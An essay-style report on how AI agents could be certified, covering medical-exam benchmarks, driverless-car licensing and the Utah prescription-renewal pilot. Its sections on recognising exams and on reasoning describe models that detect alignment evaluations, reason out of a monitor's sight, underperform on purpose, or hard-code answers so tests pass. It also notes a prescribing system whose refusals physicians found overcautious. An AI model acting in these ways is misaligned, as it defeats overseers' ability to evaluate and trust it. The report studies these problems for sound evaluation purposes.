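Researchers can check whether a model relies on the form of exam questions by changing the form while keeping the medical content the same. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct choice with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 questions. The researchers tested six models in March and April 2025.

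| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". A doctor who works out the answer before looking at the choices should notice that it is missing. The models often chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis, which suggests that they had been picking the most familiar choice. A milder explanation is that they had learned that "none" is seldom the right answer in exams. Human candidates may have the same habit, but the study did not test any. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

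*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports more recent results, from tests in September 2026. With the usual answer choices, the best models scored 94.7 percent on MedQA, where human experts score 87 percent and the pass mark is about 60 percent. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best score was 83.8 percent, below the experts' 90 percent.

The researchers then removed the choices and had another AI system judge the free-text answers. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Guessing explains only part of the fall. A model that knew 50.9 percent of the answers and guessed among four choices on the rest would score about 63 percent, so the models must have gained roughly another 19 points by recognising the right choice or ruling out wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Luna did best without choices, but its accuracy still fell from about 90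 to 66 percent.

People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce one, and no people answered these questions without the choices. Questions such as "which of these statements is true?" become nearly impossible without the list, which would exaggerate the fall in scores. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Even so, a model that scores 82 percent on a multiple-choice exam would not necessarily answer 82 percent of the same problems correctly if a doctor put them in plain words.

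Memorised questions do not seem to account for most of the models' marks. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them in training. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. If that advantage applies to a quarter of the exam, removing it would lower the overall mark by only about 2 points. This is an estimate, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices, and may have seen questions it cannot reconstruct.

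### From exam questions to patients

An exam question includes the relevant facts, but a patient may leave them out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

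| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did worse than the comparison group at naming conditions and no better at choosing an action, partly because they did not know what to mention. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but the participants often did not include it in their answer. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

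Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbots' help. In several cases the chatbot scored above 80 percent while the participants' success rate was below 20 percent. When an AI system played the patient instead, it did better than the real participants, and its results predicted theirs only weakly or not at all.

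The data come from August to October 2024, and the chatbots had no special instructions to interview anyone. Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such instructions help in *SymptomAI*, which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a medical chatbot between June 2025 and April 2026. The versions that asked follow-up questions before giving a diagnosis were 27.6 percent more accurate than the one that let the user lead. In 517 cases where the user had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the system was also significantly more likely than clinicians reading the same conversation to include that diagnosis in its top five suggestions. The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they could not examine the patient or ask their own questions. But the result shows that the failure Bean and colleagues found is not a fixed property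 of language models.

The chatbot in Breda's user-led version was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 93 to 59 percent on Bedi's altered questions. A model can therefore do badly when the form of an exam changes and still be the basis for a useful medical system. Altered exams also have to predict performance on the job, and nobody has shown that they do so better than ordinary ones.

Researchers also write tests for AI systems, called benchmarks, but many of these have weaker foundations than human exams. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found widespread gaps in the evidence that they measure what they are meant to. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these benchmarks used a contested definition of the ability they tested, or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no evidence or argument that they measured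 it.

### Asking the candidate to explain

An oral examiner who suspects that an answer was memorised can ask for reasons or change the case. With an AI system, asking for reasons is less reliable than changing the case.

A model can give a correct explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the standard school method. An examiner would have given this explanation full marks, even though the model had not used the method it described.

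Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes several experiments that cast doubt on whether these steps are a record of the models' thinking. Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Another team found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on the answers to maths questions. Much of this work used smaller or openly available models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that negative findings may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the leading companies do not publish their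 models' raw reasoning.

Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that, without writing any working, it could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning may reach a conclusion before it starts writing an explanation.

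People misreport their reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. An oral exam therefore can't depend on candidates reporting their own thinking accurately. It works if people who can explain a new case well can usually also act on that explanation. There is some evidence of this for people, since doctors who failed oral exams later faced more discipline, but there is no comparable record for AI agents.

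Asking for reasons can still expose mistakes that a multiple-choice mark doesn't show. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) examined how four small, openly available models explained their answers on Spain's exam for specialist medical training. In between 13 and 38 percent of their correct answers, the models rejected one of the other choices for a wrong reason, and they were no less confident in these answers. But this method needs good graders, and the AI system that judged the explanations marked three models' sound reasoning as wrong in one example.

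Changing the case is more promising because the examiner can see whether the candidate's plan changes in the right way, without having to believe the explanation. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for testing AI agents this way because two systems can reach the same result by different processes. In one of their examples, which used simulated walking robots, a simple controller that repeated a fixed rhythm was competitive on the usual tests with controllers that had learned to respond to sensors. When researchers made the sensor readings noisy, the learned controllers got much worse while the simple one kept working, a difference the original scores had not shown.

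### A candidate that recognises the exam

Human candidates always know when they are taking an exam, which limits what their performance shows. The airline pilots, for example, did well only when they expected the emergency. Developers of AI agents can disguise a test as ordinary work, which should make it a better guide to how the agent will behave in use, but the disguise is becoming less convincing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that many of the properties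 that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A model cannot work out why colder coolant raises a reactor's power just by realising that it is in an exam, so a high mark on new theory questions is still evidence of ability. Its answers about what it would do in an emergency are much weaker evidence of how it would behave, because it may act differently when it believes the emergency is real.

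An AI agent could also perform below its ability. If it doubted the purpose of a job, for example, it might quietly put in less effort. A theory exam would show what the agent can work out, but not whether it would use that ability in the job. The agent could also hold back in the exam itself, and professional exams have little protection against that because nearly everyone who takes one wants to pass.

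### Problems that were new to everyone

Memorisation cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose OpenAI model did this in May 2026 with the unit distance problem, a famous question in mathematics. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao had already used AI to rediscover or improve the solutions to 67 problems. Such results also count against claims that language models have a built-in limit. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025), for example, found that models often stated principles correctly without applying them reliably, and attributed this to their architecture. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that other failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025 came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete.

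Kambhampati accepts the results but doubts the usual explanation of them. He thinks models retrieve and combine pieces of reasoning from their training, and that they do this best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the outcome and so provide a clear training signal. He may be right about the mechanism, but conceptual understanding consists of what someone can do with their knowledge. A system that proves a new theorem therefore conceptually understands that part of mathematics, however it works inside.

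There is also evidence that models can build something like a device model. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered this activity, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses tasks in invented languages and argues that the results show models working with meanings and not only with patterns of words. It also warns that the models had difficulty with these tasks despite their high benchmark scores.

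Accurate predictions don't always come from a device model, though. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets until it predicted their paths very well, then gave it a small amount of data about the forces on the planets to see how it would fill in the rest. A model that had learned Newton's physics should have arrived at his law of gravity, but this one produced a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even though the model was trained on 20 billion tokens (small units of data). Kepler could describe the path of a planet without knowing about gravity, but an engineer needs Newton's law to predict what a spacecraft will do when its engine fires. The model in the experiment was small and trained only on orbits, whereas commercial language models are also trained on physics textbooks.

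The Othello and orbit studies suggest that the system and the training determine whether a model learns how the system works or only how to predict its usual behaviour. An examiner can often infer a good deal about a person's understanding of one topic from their answers about a neighbouring one, but this inference is much less safe with an AI agent. A model that has solved a famous geometry problem may or may not know what an isolation condenser's valves do when the batteries fail, and a certifier would have to test it on the condenser to find out.

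## Driverless cars as a test of licensing on performance

Regulators already allow driverless taxis, a kind of AI agent, to carry passengers in several American cities without first giving them a theory exam. The taxis' permits depend mainly on test miles and on documents the manufacturer writes, so their road record is evidence of what happens when a regulator licenses an agent based on its performance.

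### What California and Britain require

A new driver in California answers multiple-choice questions about signs and road rules, then drives with an examiner for about 20 minutes. A driverless car takes no theory test, but its practical test is far longer. In April 2026 the state adopted new rules, which the California DMV summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver on board, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the manufacturer also needs a modified permit, which requires more miles and documents, for any of seven kinds of change. One of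 these is a change in the days of operation, which a human driver can make without a new licence.

The two phases add up to 100,000 miles for a car. That is long for a road test, but it can reveal little except whether the car drives badly every day, and it is weak evidence about crashes. Human drivers in the cities where the taxi company Waymo operates are in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver has a 69 percent chance of covering 100,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver eight times as dangerous still has about a 5 percent chance.

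The manufacturer must therefore also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. This is the closest part of the process to a theory exam, but the engineers answer the questions instead of the car, and they choose many of the questions themselves. Any requirement to understand why the car behaves as it does falls on them.

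Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard rather than a required mileage. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government must write safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A human learner in Britain must answer 43 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, spot developing hazards in 14 video clips and drive for about 40 minutes with an examiner. The Act sets a standard only for how the car drives, which is what the last of these tests is meant to check.

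### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. They applied to miles the 95 percent bound for a candidate with a clean record. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile was F = 0.0000000109. The number of miles that the cars would have to drive without a death is then

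n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, even if no one died. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into service.

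The rarer an event is, the more miles a fleet must drive before its rate can be compared convincingly. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a convincing comparison of injury crashes is possible many years before one of fatal crashes.

### Waymo's record

According to its own safety data, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost Kalra and Paddock's figure. But its cars have been in fatal crashes, including crashes that other people caused. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. At the national rate, human drivers would have killed about three people over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo accepts that it cannot yet compare deaths on their own.

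Waymo's researchers compared injuries using the crash reports that the company must file with the federal government and police data on human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. They have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an outside analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and includes only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police.

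| Who did the analysis | Driverless miles | Crashes compared | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any that a person would typically report | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% fewer |

The first row means roughly three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The two analyses agree closely on injuries, so the result is hard to attribute to the company's choices. The institute found 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

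Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be closer to the British standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. A machine that never speeds and can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone could beat the average without being especially good at handling unusual situations.

Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software, because each version alone has driven too few. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic assumes that the driver's ability stays the same, which is reasonable for a person over a few years but not for software that the company keeps replacing. Waymo uses its own safety case to decide whether to release new software, and treats the crash record only as a check afterwards.

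### The Cruise collision, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise had the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that the taxi could not have predicted the accident and slowed only slightly before hitting her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. She fell out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, and the taxi's left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

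The software then had to choose between staying put and pulling out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on the kind of collision, including where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this frontal impact as a side impact and pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (Roy, 2024) reports that Exponent found the software was also wrong about her location and the car's. Yet a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car stopped. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have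 driven on without checking.

Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 100,000-mile test would therefore have had a 0.1 to 1 percent chance of exposing it.

An ordinary theory question would not have done better, because the right answer was already in the software. Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to stay still after some collisions. The car failed to identify the collision, much as surgeons who know the anatomy can misidentify a bile duct. An examiner could have exposed this gap by changing the case in a simulator and putting someone on the ground where the lidar could not detect her, but would have had to think of that case.

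Asking the engineers what the car does if a person it is tracking disappears from its sensors just before an impact might have revealed the danger, even if no one had imagined the accident. Like the question of what a condenser's valves do when the batteries fail, this one is about how the parts connect, and someone can work through it at a desk. The answer would have been that the car might drive off with the person underneath. The question looks obvious in hindsight, though, and even when Cruise knew what it was looking for, it needed about three weeks to search its driving data and run simulations.

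Cruise changed the collision software and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It installed the update on its supervised test cars but never returned to driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, saying in part that the company had not disclosed the dragging. The law firm investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with the state found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials. Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and bad internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Koopman (2024) recounts that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company then cut 24 percent of its workforce. Unlike a driving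 examiner, who sees a candidate's mistakes from the passenger seat, a regulator that relies on performance in the field has to get much of its evidence from the company.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

The second event involved no difficult diagnosis. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* notes that Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, the rule human drivers learn. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road.

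City officials described worse consequences. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), counts more than 1,500 stalled Waymo taxis. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. "Stoppages" is probably the better description, since one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

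The usual exams would not have revealed this problem. A candidate with Waymo's software would have correctly stated the rule for dark signals, and probably followed it in a road test with one dark signal and a remote worker free to answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars.

Such a service can break down when requests for help arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and that a power cut raises the number from 10 a minute to 60. The queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor sorting of the requests could make delays grow further, and points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other.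 An examiner could have exposed the weakness by asking Waymo's managers what happens when every car asks for help at once. Answering that question requires a device model of the whole service, including the people in it, and no examination of a single car would have raised it.

Human drivers were stuck in traffic too, and the police had to direct it by hand. But human drivers do not all wait for permission from the same office. Waymo's cars also share their software, so one weakness can stop a whole fleet at once.

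After the power cut, Waymo began sending its cars information about outages so that they would cross dark traffic signals more decisively, and revised its rules for asking for confirmation. It told the city's supervisors that it had also trained more hotline staff and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, but would not tell them how many cars each remote worker looks after. California's 2026 rules, which were in preparation before the power cut, require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Companies must also report when cars get stuck, which crash statistics include only if someone hits the car.

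These changes did not prevent the next jam. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that on July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. The cars had trouble with crowds and traffic this time, not a power cut, so information about power cuts could hardly have helped. The December repairs seem to have addressed power cuts without preparing the cars for a different emergency.

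### Average safety and rare failures

The Cruise fault shows that an average can hide a failure. The company estimated that the fault would have caused between 1 and 10 dangerous collisions per 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in about 21 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance. A car with this fault could therefore occasionally drive off with a person underneath it and still have a better record than people do, and someone who looked only at the average would have no reason to search for the fault.

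The same numbers support letting such a car drive, and for ordinary driving the argument from performance seems to me very hard to beat. At Waymo's current rates, every million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes. A regulator that kept the cars off the road until they passed an exam testing understanding would have to accept those crashes in the meantime, and believe that the exam would prevent more. Neither the Cruise collision nor the power cut comes close to outweighing the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it has avoided so far.

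That sentence needs a limit, however, because the choice is rarely all or nothing.

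## What a certificate for an AI agent could test

A regulator can let an agent do a few tasks under supervision and widen its permission as evidence comes in, much as a student pilot may fly alone before carrying passengers. Such permission is still rare outside driving, and most of the rules for it are drafts or have not taken effect.

### Rules and proposals at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but in June 2026 the EU postponed its performance requirements for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 15 will then require these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycles.

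Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that these requirements fit agents badly. Accuracy requires a right answer. An examiner can score an image recogniser against labelled pictures, but there is no answer key for an agent that divides scarce housing aid between competing needs. Robustness fits better, because it concerns how steadily a system behaves as conditions change. However, the Act mostly treats robustness as resilience to technical faults, achieved through backups and fail-safes, but an agent can pursue its goal in a way nobody intended without any such fault.

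Their main example is a vending machine business that Anthropic had its Claude model run. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's offices. A certificate earned at Anthropic would have been poor evidence of how Claude would perform at the Journal. The criticism is weaker for an agent that runs a machine, because engineers can usually state which temperatures, pressures or doses are unsafe.

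Article 9 of the Act requires developers to keep finding and managing risks after the system enters service. Gardhouse and colleagues think this suits agents better, although it covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or by informing users.

In aviation, EASA examines how developers built and trained a system. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning calls this learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate and shows that the training data cover them. For a camera that recognises runways, the data would have to include rain, dusk and worn paint. The developer also documents the training, tests the finished model on data it has not seen, and tests it again after installing it on the aircraft's hardware. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or work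 alongside one, and that stop learning before they enter service, so it does not cover an agent flying alone.

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a licensed professional's work. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests there. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state promised not to enforce its law on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract. The physician Eric Bressman, quoted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), thinks this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to doctors' years of testing and training.

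The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relies on supervised work instead of an entrance exam. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision after it has gone. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. They record how often they agree with the system and judge how well it took the patient's history and reasoned about symptoms.

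Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The figure rises to 97 percent if a renewal counts as appropriate when either the first physician or a second one thought so. Consulting a second physician only when the first has doubts can raise this figure but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among 1,250 patients, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals would be about 1 in 400.

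In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's suspension and objected that it had learned of the agreement late. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is a "controlled test" of safety and governance. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Physicians were still approving every renewal in August. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data in which the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests by the end of September.

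Utah nevertheless approved three more pilots in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually run without human review. One involves first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). This should help with the problem of companies evaluating their own work.

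Others want a permanent legal status for such systems. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), proposed by the Cicero Institute, a think tank, would govern clinical AI through supervised practice, as states have done with nurse practitioners. It would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what the AI may do, which would make it harder to narrow the system's scope after bad results. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft model bill for state legislatures, would recognise autonomous AI as a type of healthcare provider.

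Utah's own draft bill, published on November 24 for the 2027 session, is more cautious. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that, under the bill, AI that acts before a clinician's review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and whoever controls it could face a malpractice claim as a healthcare provider.

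| Rule or proposal | Status | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, duties not yet in effect | Output |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, duties not yet in effect | Development process, and monitoring in use |
| EASA's learning assurance | Guidance; formal specifications proposed | Development process, with tests of output |
| Doctronic's agreement | In operation | Output, and some of the recorded reasoning |
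| Utah's draft bill | Draft | Whether a clinician reviews the output |
| Cicero Institute's proposal | Proposal | Output, during supervised practice |

None of these relies mainly on the system's explanations or on inspecting its internal computation.

### Substitutes for a theory exam

According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), many tests of driving systems rely on the assumption that a driver who can handle a hard case can also handle an easier one. Simulated driving experiments suggest that this doesn't hold for AI drivers, which may manage a complex junction but fail at a simpler one. Examiners of AI agents therefore can't save time by testing only the hardest cases.

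The nearest thing to a theory exam may be a set of unpublished scenarios in which the examiner has changed how the machine works. For instance, a valve in the plant might now feed a different tank, and the agent would have to discover this and act on it. An agent that has only learned which action usually follows which reading will probably fail. The NRC's alternate-path tasks, in which the normal method fails partway, are a milder version for people. The evidence that such tests reveal a device model in an AI system is mostly indirect. For example, the model that predicted planets' paths looked competent until researchers tested it on forces. The main weakness of these tests is that they depend on the simulator working out the effects of the change correctly and on the examiners knowing what a good response would be.

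Examiners can also keep the problem the same and vary the agent's surroundings, as Landman and colleagues did when they gave pilots the same stall with and without warning. Cherep and colleagues give a formal reason for doing this. If two agents get the same score but differ in a property the certifier cares about, such as robustness, the score does not identify that property, and the certifier needs another test that separates the agents. In one of their examples, two agents each change a faulty program so that it passes every test, but one repairs the fault and the other writes in special answers for the failing cases.

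Their group built a tool that intercepts web pages and changes one detail at a time before a shopping agent sees them. Leading agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges. This method shows what influences an agent, but the certifier still has to decide which of those influences are appropriate. Price should affect a shopper's choice, for example, but a plant operator's polite tone should not affect a chemical dose. An agent that recognises the test can also behave better than it would at work.

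A certifier can also check whether an agent's predictions match its actions. The examiner pauses a simulation, asks the agent to predict what each of two actions would do, and then lets it choose one. Comparing the predictions with the outcome tests the agent's device model, and comparing them with the choice tests whether the agent uses what it knows. Pilots face a similar test when they explain a glide on the ground and then fly one. The method is better than asking for reasons because neither comparison depends on the agent describing its own thinking accurately. But agreement between prediction and choice is weak evidence by itself, since an AI model can be consistent and still wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 often was in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues. Asking for predictions may also prompt the agent to consider consequences it would otherwise have ignored, so examiners should leave the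 question out of some runs.

Inspecting a model's internal computation has no real counterpart in human exams. A certifier could look for an internal record of whether a valve is open, alter it, and see whether the agent's actions change to match, as researchers did with the Othello model. In principle, this could expose an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, while a plant has thousands of parts. Cherep and colleagues consider such work complementary to theirs but hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. For now, this kind of inspection is probably more useful for explaining a failure than for deciding which agents pass.

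Surgical boards rely partly on records of training, such as a resident's log of operations. The equivalent for an agent would list the data and simulators it learned from, the behaviour its training rewarded, and the failures its developers found. A certifier could use this record to choose test cases unlike those in training. The drawback is that the developer writes the record. Doctronic's application, for instance, cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. Two founders of the company co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. A new model also has no similarly trained predecessors whose results the certifier could consult.

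Finally, a certificate can limit what the agent may do and require it to hand everything else to a person. Hospitals similarly limit which operations each surgeon may perform, and the NRC's lighter exams for safer reactors follow a related idea. Doctronic's system covers about 190 drugs and excludes injections and controlled substances. Such limits are easy to enforce when software can check each case against a list, but harder when the agent has to notice that a case is unusual, because noticing may require the understanding that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

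The person also has to be able to take over, which Waymo's remote workers could not do fast enough during the San Francisco power cut. Nonalgorithmic lists practices that Utah's draft bill would not count as meaningful review, including checking only a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, letting the output go ahead unless someone objects, and giving the reviewer too little time or information. By that standard, neither of Doctronic's later phases includes meaningful review.

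### Copies, updates, repetition and leaked questions

Unlike human operators, copies of an agent all have the same misunderstandings. Suppose two hundred plants each have one human operator, who has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding a certain valve. About ten operators will get it wrong, and there is almost no chance that thirty will. If copies of one agent run the plants instead, there is a 5 percent chance that all two hundred have the flaw, and otherwise none do. The average is ten in both cases, but a cold snap that triggers the agent's fault everywhere could leave a whole region without safe water. This is a reason to set a higher pass mark for an agent than for one person, although engineers who find the flaw at one plant can correct it at all of them.

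An update to an agent can immediately make its certificate out of date. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had judged 31 percent of its refusals overcautious. The tuned system might do better, but the 91 percent agreement was measured on the earlier version. New instructions, new tools or a new underlying model from another supplier can also change an agent's behaviour. Utah's draft bill would therefore require hospitals to record which version of each tool they run.

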